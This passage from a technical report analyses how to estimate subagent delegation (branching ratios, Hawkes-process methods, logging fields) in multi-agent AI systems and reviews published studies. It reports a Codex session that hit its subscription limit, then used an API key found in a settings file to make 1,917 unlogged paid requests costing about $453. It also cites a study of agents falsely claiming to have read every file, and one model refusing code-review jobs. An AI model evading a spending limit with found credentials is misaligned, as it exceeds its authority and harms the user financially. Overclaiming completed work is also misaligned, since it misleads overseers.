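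The model also has no measured value of η for any real fleet. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and call the branching matrix the hardest part to estimate. Their simulations check the mathematics rather than the behavior of deployed agents, and they match the formula for the long-run rate to about 1%. That figure leaves out a run at η = 0.95, which they excluded because its estimate varied too much.

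Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) use data from real agents in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, but the events they model are errors. For instance, one coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong path and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. They fitted models to sessions from five software repositories and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. Models that took earlier errors into account predicted the timing of later ones better than models that did not (a log-likelihood gain of about 10, with a 90% interval from 3 to 18). The analysis is exploratory and the error labels are provisional. It gives some evidence that errors cluster, but none about whether agent starts do.

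*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) uses a Hawkes process to set when simulated email users become active, because language models queried at fixed intervals respond too often. The process combines a daily rhythm with bursts in each agent's own activity, while the language models determine how agents respond to each other. The number of agents does not grow in this simulation either.

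### What timing adds when the log records parents

A delegation log that names each agent's parent preserves the family tree, so an analyst can count children directly and compare their average, or the matrix for several roles, with the threshold. Estimating n from start times is necessary only if the log doesn't record parents. *Exponential moments for Hawkes processes under minimal assumptions* (2025) points out that the tree is lost once only the times and types of events remain. Seismologists have a similar problem, since they can't see which earthquake triggered which and have to infer the tree from times and places.

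When a log records each agent's parent, the Hawkes model is mainly useful for predicting how fast the system grows and how uneven its load is. The log also shows the delay between a parent's start and each of its children's starts, so an analyst can measure the kernel instead of assuming its shape.

The earlier system with ten requests an hour and a ratio of 0.6 starts an average of 600 agents a day. If the starts were unrelated, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 24. In a Hawkes process, the variance over a long period is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − n)², which raises the standard deviation to about 61. If agents start children in threes and the ratio stays at 0.6, the standard deviation is about 83. These figures assume that requests arrive independently at a constant rate and that most trees finish within a day.

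Over shorter periods, the delay between a parent starting and its children starting also matters. If children start within seconds of their parents, the whole tree needs computing capacity almost at once, while the same tree spread over hours may never cause a queue. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) measured a similar effect in market data from a futures exchange, where packets arrive in bursts close to the Hawkes threshold. In a simulated receiver that needed 32 microseconds per packet, the slowest 1% of packets took at least four to five times that long. When the same number of packets arrived at random, queueing delays were small. A similar queue could form wherever delegating agents share model servers or a request limit.

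## How is delegation fan-out measured?

The most direct way to measure delegation is to record which agent started each agent and count the children. Several agent tools keep such records, but the simplest average, the number of children per agent, is below one for every finished tree, however readily the agents delegate. Without parent records, an analyst can estimate the branching ratio from start times, but ordinary changes in workload can then look like delegation with a ratio close to the threshold of one.

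### Parent identifiers, traces and tool calls

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. A span records one operation, such as a model request or a tool call, and a trace joins related spans into a tree. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a subagent's spans sit beneath the parent agent's tool call that started it, so one trace shows the whole delegation chain. Telemetry is off by default, and tracing is still in beta.

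The spans for model requests and tool calls also carry an agent ID and a parent ID. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* notes that Claude Code gained these identifiers some weeks before its subagents could start others. Anthropic leaves out the parent ID for the main session and for agents that the main session starts directly. In the earlier code review, with one root, three reviewers and two verifiers, only the verifiers have a parent ID. An analyst who treated every agent without one as a root would count four roots and two children instead of one root and five children. However, the reviewers have agent IDs and the root doesn't, so the analyst can tell them apart and attach the reviewers to the main session.

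Claude Code also saves each subagent's transcript on the user's machine. *Inside the subagent trace file*, which examined a version from before nesting, found no parent field in the transcript. The folder identifies the parent session, and a companion file identifies the tool call that started the subagent. An analyst who copies only the transcripts into one folder loses both links.

Counting agents is more reliable than counting calls to the spawning tool. A user or a permission rule may reject a call, and Claude Code then records the decision, but according to Anthropic no result follows. A single workflow call, however, can start hundreds of agents, all of which the analyst can find by their shared run ID.

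OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which is still in development, defines shared names for such records, including one span for creating an agent and others for invoking one. Neither kind of span exactly matches the definition of a child. Creation spans typically describe agents on remote services, while invocation spans cover both remote and local agents (Greptime, 2026). If a parent invokes the same agent twice, counting invocations gives two children instead of one.

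OpenClaw, another agent system, records which session started each subagent. But its session lists show finished children only for a short time, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, so an analyst who counts from those lists will miss most of them. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, OpenHands and Goose can also export traces, while Hermes relies more on transcripts and has an open request for records with stable IDs and parent-child timing.

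### Fan-out, depth, size and concurrency

| Measure | What it counts | In the code review | Use for estimating m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | Children an agent starts over its lifetime | 3 for the root, 2 for one reviewer, 0 for the others | Average it over agents that could delegate |
| Depth | Links from the root to the deepest agent | 2 | None on its own |
| Tree size | All agents ever in the tree | 6 | Average it over many complete trees, if m is below one |
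| Peak concurrency | The most agents running at once | Depends on timing | None on its own |

Depth doesn't determine the branching ratio. If depth is capped at five, a chain with one child per agent and a tree with three children per agent both stop at depth five.

Peak concurrency depends on how long agents run and how often users send requests. The earlier system with 25 agent starts an hour has five agents running on average if each runs for 12 minutes, and ten if each runs for 24 minutes. The branching ratio is 0.6 in both cases. The number of children running at once also differs from fan-out. OpenClaw by default lets each agent have five active children, but an agent that starts new ones as others finish could start fifty over its lifetime.

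### Why the pooled average is always below one

The obvious estimate of m is the pooled average, the total number of children divided by the total number of agents. In any finished tree of N agents, every agent except the root is a child, so this estimate is always (N − 1)/N. The earlier session with four helpers, for example, gives 4/5.

Adding more sessions doesn't remove this limit. Over many finished trees, the pooled average is

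1 − 1/(average tree size)

A pooled average of 0.99 therefore shows only that the trees have 100 agents on average. The pooled average would be the same if every root started 99 helpers that never delegated, or if agents delegated heavily until a cap stopped them.

Suppose every agent starts three children, but a depth cap prevents agents at depth five from starting any:

| Depth | Agents | Children they start |
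|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 81 | 243 |
| 5 | 243 | 0 |
| Total | 364 | 363 |

The 121 agents that could delegate spawned 363 subagents, an average of 3 each. The pooled average over all 364 agents is 0.997, which looks just subcritical, but it includes the two-thirds of agents at depth five, which have no children because of the depth cap rather than their own behavior.

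### Estimating the ratio by generation

The correct estimate divides children by the agents that had a chance to start them. If Z₀ is the number of roots across all sessions and Z₁ to Z₅ are the numbers of agents at each depth, the estimate with a cap at depth five is

m̂ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄ + Z₅) / (Z₀ + Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄)

Agents at the depth cap count as children in the numerator but not as potential parents in the denominator. Specialists that cannot delegate at any depth should be left out of both.

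The same correction matters when growth is less extreme. Under the earlier rule, an agent starts three children with probability 0.4 and otherwise works alone, so m is 1.2. With a cap at depth five, 1,000 sessions contain about 9,930 agents on average, of which 8,930 are children. The pooled average is 0.90 children per agent. Excluding the roughly 2,490 agents at the cap from the denominator gives 1.2.

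The denominator of the branching ratio must include agents that could have delegated but did not. Otherwise, every agent counted has at least one child, and the ratio can never fall below one. For example, if each agent has a 0.2 probability of delegating and spawns three subagents when it does, the branching ratio is 0.6, but counting only the agents that delegate would give three.

Comparing each generation with the one before also helps. Suppose 100 roots start 600 children, which start 300 grandchildren, which start 30 agents that don't delegate. The overall ratio is 930/1,030, or 0.90, but the ratios by depth are 6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. No single number describes these agents well, and applying 0.90 to every generation would give a wrong forecast at every depth.

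### When the pooled average works

The pooled average is valid if the branching ratio m is below one, the trees are complete, and few agents reach a cap. The expected tree size is then close to 1/(1 − m), so the pooled average is close to m. For example, if each agent has three possible children, each spawned with probability 0.2, and depth is capped at five, the pooled average is 0.58, compared with a true ratio of 0.6.

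The same result holds for Hawkes processes. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, note that when the background rate is constant and the branching ratio n is below one, n equals the share of events triggered by earlier events. An operator who sees 25 agent starts an hour, ten of them from user requests, can therefore estimate the ratio as 15/25, or 0.6. The log only has to distinguish root agents from subagents, without recording which agent started which.

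The pooled average can't test whether the branching ratio is below one, because the average is always below one, whatever the true ratio. Without a cap, the trees that die out when m = 1.2 have a pooled average of 0.81, as in the earlier example. The analyst should therefore start with the estimate by generation and use the pooled average only if that estimate is clearly below one.

### Sessions that are still running

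Counting an agent that is still running as finished makes the measured ratio too low, because the agent may start more children later. If the delay between a parent's start and its children's starts follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 minutes, a parent has started 63% of its children on average after 12 minutes and 95% after 36 minutes. With a true ratio of 1.2, agents that started 12 minutes ago have 0.76 children on average, so a growing system would look as if it were shrinking.

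Leaving out unfinished sessions underrepresents large trees, because they usually take longer to finish. A better method is to choose all agents that started before a cutoff time and follow each for the same period, long enough for nearly all of their children to appear. Children that start after the cutoff still count.

The start of the observation period causes a similar error, because an agent whose parent started before logging began may look like a root. Filimonov and Sornette describe both edge effects in fitted Hawkes models, where each makes the estimated ratio too low.

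Claude Code exports traces every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that killing the process also loses any traces not yet exported. An operator is most likely to kill a session whose tree has grown out of control, so the missing records may come from the trees that matter most.

### Children missing from the log

An agent can start programs whose activity never appears in the agent's own log. For example, in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, posted on OpenAI's developer forum in August 2026, a user described splitting a large image and video analysis job across ten Codex sessions. One session reached its subscription limit and then wrote Python scripts that called OpenAI's paid API, using a key from a settings file in the working folder.

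The scripts made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453. Codex's request log contained none of them, because separate Python processes had made the calls. OpenAI's request log for the project did not record them either, because the user had not turned it on beforehand. The user found the requests on the billing dashboard.

Although the user called the scripts "sub-agents", these requests were plain model calls and don't count as children when measuring growth. The gap in the records therefore doesn't hide a supercritical tree in this case, but a script that launched full coding agents would have left the same gap.

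Even a modest gap in the log can move the estimate across the threshold of 1. If a fifth of all starts bypass the log, a true ratio of 1.2 appears as 0.96. The same error occurs if the hidden agents keep their own logs but don't name a parent, because each then looks like a root. Scheduled agents may cause this error. *Span Schema*, which describes a trace format for OpenClaw, gives scheduled agents their own type of session key, so an analyst would need another record to learn whether a person or an agent set up the schedule.

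When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the current trace's ID to shell commands, and a program that reads this ID can attach its own spans to the tree. Non-interactive Claude Code sessions do this, but interactive ones ignore the ID. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't pass on the settings that determine where telemetry goes, so the new program needs its own. If a script emits no spans, the trace shows only the command that launched it.

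Billing records provide an independent check. If agents have their own API keys, an operator can compare the requests on the bill with those in the agent logs. A large difference shows that some activity is missing, though not how many agents were involved.

### Large trees and averages over sessions

A few sessions can determine the whole estimate. Suppose the root works alone in 999 sessions, and one more session produces the 364-agent tree. The estimate by generation is 363 children divided by 1,120 agents that could delegate, or 0.32. Without the large session it is zero, and neither figure describes both kinds of session.

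The usual formula for a margin of error treats agents as independent, but agents in one session share a task and often a set of instructions. It is safer to resample whole sessions at random many times and recalculate the ratio each time. In this example, about 37% of the resamples leave out the large session and give a ratio of zero, so the estimate of 0.32 is very uncertain.

Spawning subagents in batches also increases the uncertainty, even when agents are independent. At a true ratio of 1.2, a sample of 1,000 agents gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07 if the number of children follows a Poisson distribution. If each agent instead starts 20 children with probability 0.06 and none otherwise, the margin is about ±0.29, so the analyst can't tell whether the ratio is above one.

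Averaging over sessions rather than agents causes a different error. If an analyst calculates children per agent in each session and then takes the mean, a root that worked alone gets as much weight as a tree of 100 agents. For example, when each agent has a 0.2 probability of spawning three children and otherwise spawns none, the branching ratio is 0.6, but 80% of sessions have a ratio of zero and the mean over sessions is about 0.16. Adding up children and potential parents across all sessions before dividing avoids this error.

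### Estimating the ratio from start times

If a log contains only the times at which agents started, an analyst has to infer delegation from how strongly the starts cluster. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, propose a simple method that doesn't require choosing a kernel. The analyst divides the record into windows of equal length, counts the events in each, and calculates

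n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

The long-run variance of a Hawkes process, as given earlier, is mean/(1 − n)², and solving for n gives n = 1 − √(mean/variance). Unrelated events that arrive at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, so n = 0. The earlier system averaged 600 starts a day with a standard deviation of about 61, which is a variance of 3,750, so the estimate of n is 1 − √(600/3,750), or 0.6.

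The windows must be long enough to contain most of the children that each event triggers, because shorter windows separate parents from children and make the estimate too low. Very long windows leave too few counts to measure the variance well, so Hardiman and Bouchaud recommend windows that cover most of the correlation between events but still give a reliable variance.

For delegation, the method has two further problems. It relies on the Poisson number of children in a Hawkes process, so batches inflate the estimate. It also treats changes in the number of user requests as triggering. The following figures come from applying the formula to systems with known ratios:

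| System | Window | True ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson number of children, average delay of 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Same | 1 hour | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Same | 1 day | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Children in threes | 1 day | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Children in twenties | 1 day | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| No delegation, 300 requests on weekdays and 60 on weekend days | 1 day | 0 | 0.86 |

In the last system no agent ever starts another, but quiet weekends alone produce an estimate of 0.86.

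### The dispute over ratios near one

Researchers in finance have argued about this problem since the early 2010s. Hardiman and Bouchaud recount that Filimonov and Sornette fitted Hawkes processes to price changes in a US stock index future and found that the branching ratio rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to about 0.65 in 2010. Filimonov and Sornette took this as evidence that trading increasingly triggered more trading. Hardiman, Bouchaud and a colleague replied that the ratio was about one throughout when the model allowed for triggering over longer periods.

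Filimonov and Sornette then tested whether a ratio near one could appear without any triggering. They generated artificial data in which events on each trading day were independent and occurred at a daily rate taken from the real market, so the true ratio was zero. When they fitted the Hawkes model over two-month periods, it gave ratios close to one for most of 1998 to 2012. A standard test of fit didn't reveal the error.

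Milder changes also had large effects on the fitted ratio. Joining two series with ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 gave a fitted ratio of 0.8, higher than either. Joining two series that both had a ratio of 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40% gave 0.9.

Imprecise timestamps can also inflate the fitted ratio. In another test, Filimonov and Sornette grouped independent events into one-second bundles and then spread each bundle over a much shorter interval. The fitted ratio was about 0.86, although the true ratio was again zero. Analysts of agent logs should therefore use each agent's start time, not the time a batch of records reached the server.

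Hardiman and Bouchaud's 2014 method clarified the disagreement but didn't settle it. Their estimates matched Filimonov and Sornette's with windows of 10 to 30 seconds and approached one as the windows grew longer. They acknowledge that this treats slow changes in activity as part of the Hawkes process, and that the conclusion holds only if such a process describes the market exactly. Long windows are needed to capture slow triggering, but they also include more changes in the background rate, and event times alone don't reliably separate the two.

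Maciejewski shows the appropriate caution about the exchange data described earlier, leaving open why orders reach the exchange so close together.

The branching ratio is easier to estimate for delegation than for markets, because an operator can usually record which agents were started by users, while nobody can label every trade as a reaction to news or to another trade. With these root agents labelled, extra user requests on a busy Monday aren't mistaken for delegation, and the analyst doesn't have to infer the background rate.

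### When only some activity is recorded

Operators may keep only part of their records to save storage. If they keep every record from one session in ten, chosen at random, the trees are complete and the estimate by generation still works. If they keep the records of one agent in ten, the sample includes on average only a tenth of each sampled parent's children, so a ratio of 1.2 appears as 0.12. The analyst can correct this by dividing by the sampling rate, if the rate is known and every agent is equally likely to be kept.

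*Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (Wilting and Priesemann, 2016) addresses a harder case, in which the analyst has only counts of activity over time and doesn't know what share of the activity they cover. The paper is mainly about neurons and infectious diseases. In its model, the expected activity in the next time step is m times the current activity plus a constant outside input. If the record is complete, plotting each step's activity against the previous step's gives a line with slope m.

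Missing records make the slope much too small. In a simulated network with a true ratio of 0.9, observing 10% of the units gave an estimate of 0.31, and observing 1% gave 0.05. A longer recording doesn't help, because the error comes from the missing units.

Their correction compares activity over several time gaps. The slope between activity now and activity k steps later is

rₖ = b × mᵏ

Incomplete observation changes b but not m. If the slopes at one, two and three steps are 0.27, 0.243 and 0.219, each slope after the first is 0.9 times the one before, so m is 0.9 even though every slope is much smaller. Wilting and Priesemann checked the method on measles reports from Germany, which they considered nearly complete. When they randomly removed cases, the usual estimate fell, while theirs stayed the same.

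The method assumes a steady outside input, which agent systems rarely have. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) reports that the method gives wrong estimates when the input varies. If the average level differs between repeated recordings, calculating the slopes for each recording and then averaging them gives better results. An analyst could treat each working day as a separate recording, but this would not correct for changes within the day.

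Agents also make it hard to choose a time step. In Wilting and Priesemann's model, one generation takes one step, while agents start children after varying delays. For the Hawkes system with a ratio of 0.6 and an average delay of five minutes, the method gives 0.92 with one-minute steps and 0.67 with five-minute steps, even with complete data. These numbers describe how quickly activity fades per step, not how many children an agent has. The method is therefore better suited to detecting changes in one system over time than to comparing its ratio with the threshold.

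### What a deployment should log

| Record | Why the estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| A permanent ID for each agent, kept when the agent resumes and new for each replacement | Prevents double counting and keeps retries separate |
| The parent's ID, with an explicit label for roots | Separates children from new requests |
| How the agent started, such as by tool, workflow, shell command or schedule | Shows which routes the log covers |
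| Depth, role and whether the agent could start children | Determines which agents belong in the denominator |
| Requests to start an agent that a rule or user refused | Shows where limits reduced the number of children |
| Start time, end time and reason for ending | Identifies unfinished and killed agents |
| The sampling rule and any known loss of records | Allows a correction for missing agents |
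| Model requests billed to each key | Reveals activity missing from the agent logs |

When an agent starts, the log needs to record whether it can delegate, because an operator may later change the depth cap or the agent's tools. OpenClaw, for instance, applies the current cap to existing sessions, so raising the cap can let an agent delegate when it couldn't at the start. The log should also record each such change and its time.

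A published ratio should come with the number of children, the number of agents able to delegate, and how long the analyst followed each agent. It should also be broken down by depth and role, with a margin of error from resampling whole sessions and the share of children that came from the largest sessions. For the 1,000 sessions above, the operator would report a ratio of 0.32, based on 363 children from 1,120 agents able to delegate, and note that all 363 children came from one session.

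## How much do agents delegate in practice?

Some coding agents start subagents in most of their runs without the user asking, while others never do. Researchers have published much less about how often subagents start subagents of their own, which determines whether a tree of agents keeps growing. The largest dataset follows subtasks within groups of fixed size, and work on recursive systems mostly measures their performance rather than the size of their trees.

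### Delegation without a request

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave agents five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, mainly to test whether they falsely report having read every file. The prompts neither required nor prohibited subagents, so the runs also show which agents delegate without being told to. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs that involved code.

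| Model | Coding tool | Runs with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 of 100 |
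| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Codex | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0 of 40 |

The instructions built into each tool probably explain part of the difference. Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report in which a Claude Code user says the tool instructs Opus 5, and no other model, not to start subagents unless the user asks. Codex also started subagents only on explicit request, as of OpenAI's May 2026 guide. The model matters too, since the GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models all ran in Claude Code and their rates still ranged from 45% to 74%.

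Delegation also depended on the job. All five of Grok's delegating runs were reviews of mathematical proofs, the job with the most text. Even those files would have filled less than half of the context window of Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, so when these two models delegated, it was not because the material was too long to read.

A direct instruction overrides all of these differences. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or not to use them. The models started at least one subagent in all 600 runs with the first instruction and in none of the 600 with the second. Opus 5 and the GPT models went from never delegating to always delegating because of one sentence in the prompt. The models reported 70% of the defects planted in the files when they used subagents and 50% when they didn't.

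These figures describe root agents only. Sonnet 5's 61% is the probability that the root has any children, so its average fan-out is 0.61 times the number of subagents it starts when it delegates. That product exceeds one if a delegating root starts at least two subagents, but the tree can still be far below the threshold for unlimited growth. For example, if the root starts four reviewers each time it delegates, and every agent below the root has a 5% chance of starting four more, then the root has 2.44 children on average, later agents have 0.2, and the average tree has about four agents. The published rates are equally consistent with reviewers delegating as readily as the root, in which case the branching ratio would be 2.44 and the tree could grow without limit.

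### How models choose helpers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model has to delegate. The root agent, called the orchestrator, is not allowed to use tools or answer by itself. For each helper, it writes a role and a subtask, selects tools, and picks one of six smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the eight tasks is a treasure hunt on a hidden map, where the orchestrator can start fast scouts that find keys and open chests, and slower carriers that bring the chests back.

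Orchestrators chose better when they had evidence of how each helper model performs. They began with descriptions based on public information. Gao and colleagues then added lessons from earlier runs, which raised GPT-5.4's scores on all four tasks tested. Removing the notes on how each helper model had performed lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.75 points for the short practical tips and 1.2 points for the workflow templates. Removing the notes had the largest effect on finding the cause of a software failure, where the score fell from 16.4 to 12.6.

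The models also differed in how many helpers they kept running at once. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work with only a moderate number. This average does not measure fan-out, and even fan-out would not indicate growth here. Only the orchestrator creates agents, so the branching ratio to compare with the threshold is zero, however many helpers it starts.

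### Trees in recursive systems

Several research systems do let subagents delegate. In the web-search system that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *WebSwarm*, each agent below the root works in one of four modes:

- An *atom* agent looks up a fact by itself.
- A *deep* agent sends out searchers and verifiers in turn to identify an unknown target, and all of them are atom agents.
- An *entity_collect* agent sends out several atom agents in parallel to list the members of a set.
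- A *wide* agent splits a large collection job among agents in any of the four modes.

Only a wide agent can have children that delegate further, so the tree can keep growing below the root only if wide agents start other wide agents. The spectral radius of the matrix for several roles described earlier equals the average number of wide agents that one wide agent starts. The other modes affect only the size of the tree.

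For example, suppose a wide agent starts eight atom agents, one deep agent with four atom agents of its own, and an average of 0.5 wide agents. It has 9.5 children on average, but the ratio that determines growth is 0.5. A tree that starts from one wide agent contains an average of two wide agents and 28 agents in total. Doubling the number of atom agents would make the tree larger but leave the ratio at 0.5, while doubling the number of wide agents each one starts would raise the ratio to the threshold of 1.

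In tests by Song and colleagues, agents scored higher when their subagents could also delegate. When only the root agent could delegate, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts, fell from 68.0% to 63.5%. On two tests that ask for tables of information, the score for correct cells fell from 74.4 to 68.4 and from 58.4 to 55.8.

How much a wide agent delegates also depends on what it knows beforehand. In WebSwarm, a separate agent first checks whether the information is on a few summary pages or scattered over many sites. Without this check, scores stayed almost the same, but the average number of web searches and page visits rose by 75% on one test and 63% on the other. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to redundant or badly divided subtasks. These percentages cover only searches and page visits, so they do not measure the change in the number of agents.

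*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) describes a system whose trees can be extremely wide. The root agent writes a script that starts many subagents at once, each with the same tools as its parent, including the ability to start more. By default, recursion stops at a depth of three. In the paper's main example, the script starts one subagent for each of the 1,772 entries in a document. If none of these delegates, the tree has 1,773 agents on two levels. Giving each subagent ten entries would reduce the root's fan-out about tenfold, to 178, without affecting whether the tree keeps growing.

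Subagents in this study had little reason to delegate further, since each entry in the test questions could be judged separately. The scores do not measure how often a subagent started agents of its own. Lumer and colleagues report in their main results that every run produced a spawning script, but in discussing failures they mention a few runs in which the root answered directly. The root therefore delegated in all or nearly all runs.

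Training can change how readily agents delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to pass subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can branch in any pattern up to a depth limit. It trains all the agents in a tree together and reports positive results at depths greater than one, which earlier work had struggled to achieve. A branching ratio measured before such training would not apply afterwards, even with the same tools and depth limit.

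Ke's test of Quine, described earlier, is a rare case with counts available for each generation. The root agent spawned 10 workers, which spawned an average of 2.5 subagents each, and those subagents spawned none. One demonstration can't establish a general pattern, but the result is consistent with agents delegating less as their tasks get smaller.

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* reports that repeated runs of its firmware-analysis system use very similar numbers of agents. The number would vary much more in a branching process near the threshold. For example, if each agent starts three children with probability 0.3 and none otherwise, the average tree has 10 agents, with a standard deviation of about 43. The system divides its work by directory, file and function and limits depth and branching, so the firmware itself probably determines much of the tree's shape.

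### The largest study counts subtasks

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) has far more data on delegation than any of these system papers. Venkatesh and Cui ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on tasks from four benchmarks, covering general questions, software bugs, planning and teamwork. They tested seven communication layouts, from a chain to a fully connected network, and repeated each setting five times, for a total of about 98,000 runs. The standard setup used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not describe the models of late 2026.

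In these runs, an agent could delegate a subtask, revise or contradict a claim, or merge several claims into one. A delegation cascade is one delegated subtask and all the subtasks that descend from it. Venkatesh and Cui analysed 342,300 cascades, about 3.5 per run, though a summary in their appendix gives the total as about 300,000. About 27% of the cascades had at least five subtasks, and the largest had 118.

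Venkatesh and Cui fixed the number of agents at the start of each run, so these subtasks went to existing agents. The counting rule for growth does not count such subtasks as children, so a cascade of 118 subtasks may have added no agents.

The largest cascades were bigger in larger groups, but larger groups also had more work. A separate program expanded the workload before each run to keep all the agents busy. Its formula leaves five starting tasks at five for a group of eight agents but expands them to 105 for a group of 512. The bigger cascades may therefore be due to the bigger workload rather than a greater readiness to delegate. Each run also ended after 20 steps, which limited how far any cascade could develop.

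The paper includes a growth parameter, λ, the average number of new claims that an agent generates from each claim it selects. In the theoretical part, Venkatesh and Cui place the usual branching threshold at λ = 1 and conclude that coordination operates near it. However, they do not estimate λ in the main text or the appendices. Even an estimate would not give the branching ratio of agents, because λ also counts revisions, contradictions and merged claims.

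The published cascade sizes give a rough lower bound on the average number of further subtasks each subtask leads to. If 27% of cascades have at least five members and the rest have at least one, the average cascade has at least 2.08 members. The formula for the pooled average then gives at least 0.52 further subtasks per subtask. This doesn't show whether the system is above or below the threshold, because the pooled average is below one for any set of finished trees.

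### Does the tail point to a critical process?

The idea of a near-critical system comes from the shape of the size distribution. Venkatesh and Cui found that cascades with at least five members roughly follow a power law with a cutoff:

P(size = x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/c)

The exponent α sets how quickly cascades become rarer as they get larger, and c is the size beyond which they become rarer even faster. For delegation, α was 2.28 (uncertainty interval 2.24 to 2.32).

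A critical Galton-Watson process also produces a power law, as long as the number of children has a finite variance, but its exponent is 3/2. The value follows from counting children. A tree of n agents contains n − 1 children in total, and a standard theorem gives the probability of such a tree as 1/n times the probability that n independent draws from the offspring distribution add up to n − 1. At a branching ratio of one, these draws add up to n on average, with a standard deviation of σ√n. The probability of getting exactly n − 1 is therefore about 1/(σ√(2πn)), which gives

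P(size = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) / (σ√(2π))

Leaving the cutoff aside, an exponent of 3/2 means about 32% of the cascades with five or more members reach 50, while an exponent of 2.28 means about 5% do. In a critical process with a Poisson number of children, about 25,000 of the 342,300 cascades would have more than 118 members, the largest size that Venkatesh and Cui observed. The limits on steps and tasks could explain why such large cascades are missing, but not why the distribution is already steeper among the smaller ones.

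Several other processes come closer to the measured exponent:

| Process | Exponent for large trees |
|---|---|
| Critical, with a finite variance in the number of children | 1.5 |
| Critical, with an infinite variance | Between 1.5 and 2 |
| A mixture of systems with ratios spread evenly between zero and one | 2 |
| Subcritical, with a power law in the number of children | The same as for the number of children, above 2 |

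The last row describes a system in which large trees come from one member with an unusually large fan-out, while the branching ratio stays below one. The mixture in the third row is also plausible, because the 342,300 cascades come from many tasks and layouts, which may have different ratios. Venkatesh and Cui also found that agents prefer to work on claims that already have a lot of activity. This preference can produce a heavy tail without a ratio near one, and it violates the independence that a Galton-Watson process assumes.

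Ignoring a cutoff can also distort the fitted exponent. If sizes follow the critical law with a cutoff at 30, fitting a plain power law to sizes of five and above gives an exponent of about 2.2. But Venkatesh and Cui say they included a cutoff when fitting separate exponents for each task and layout. For delegation, these exponents average exactly 2.28, so ignoring the cutoff probably doesn't explain the result.

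The separately fitted exponents for delegation range from 1.94, for planning tasks in a mesh network, to 2.64, for question answering in a chain. But changing the layout from a chain to a star lowers the exponent by exactly 0.16 for every task, and it does the same for revisions, contradictions and merges. All 64 published exponents fit this pattern to the second decimal, with one fixed amount for each task and one for each layout. Sampling error alone should make separate fits to real data deviate from the pattern by a few hundredths. Venkatesh and Cui don't explain the regularity, and until someone reproduces the fits, the exponents are weak evidence for any particular process.

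The cutoff can't replace λ either. In a Galton-Watson process with a Poisson number of children and a branching ratio of m, the cutoff for trees that end is 1/(m − 1 − ln m). The largest cutoff that Venkatesh and Cui report for delegation is 61, which corresponds to a ratio of either 0.83 or 1.19. Finished trees have the same distribution of sizes in both cases, so to tell them apart the analyst would need to know how many trees were still growing at the end of the run.

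### A simulated ratio of 0.975

Battala measured how much compute recursion adds in a small simulation with 36 usable trials. A program searched each model response for certain patterns of reasoning and triggered follow-up calls when it found them. Compute amplification was the factor by which these calls increased compute over that of a single response. The median amplification was 13.40 times in the variant with moderate autonomy, and the highest in any trial was 55.68 times, at a branching factor of 0.975.

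Branching theory gives an expected tree size of 1/(1 − 0.975), or 40. The highest trial was about 39% above that, which is consistent with the theory because individual tree sizes vary widely this close to the threshold. With a Poisson number of children, the standard deviation of the tree size would be about 250.

The comparison may also be partly circular. Any finished tree of 40 members has 39 children, or 0.975 per member, which is the ratio reported here. If Battala calculated the branching factor from the calls in that trial, the formula just returns the number of calls. The trial would then have made 40 calls that each used 1.4 times as much compute as a single response, for example because later calls had to process more text. Battala's fitted model is consistent with this, since it projects an amplification of almost 100 times at about 60 calls, or roughly 1.7 times per call.

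The simulation shows how quickly costs can rise when a program keeps triggering further calls. It does not show how often agents delegate, because the surrounding program decided when to delegate and the calls had no native delegation tool. A ratio of 0.975 therefore reflects Battala's rules for triggering calls, not the behavior of agents in use.

### Which runaway runs does the ratio explain?

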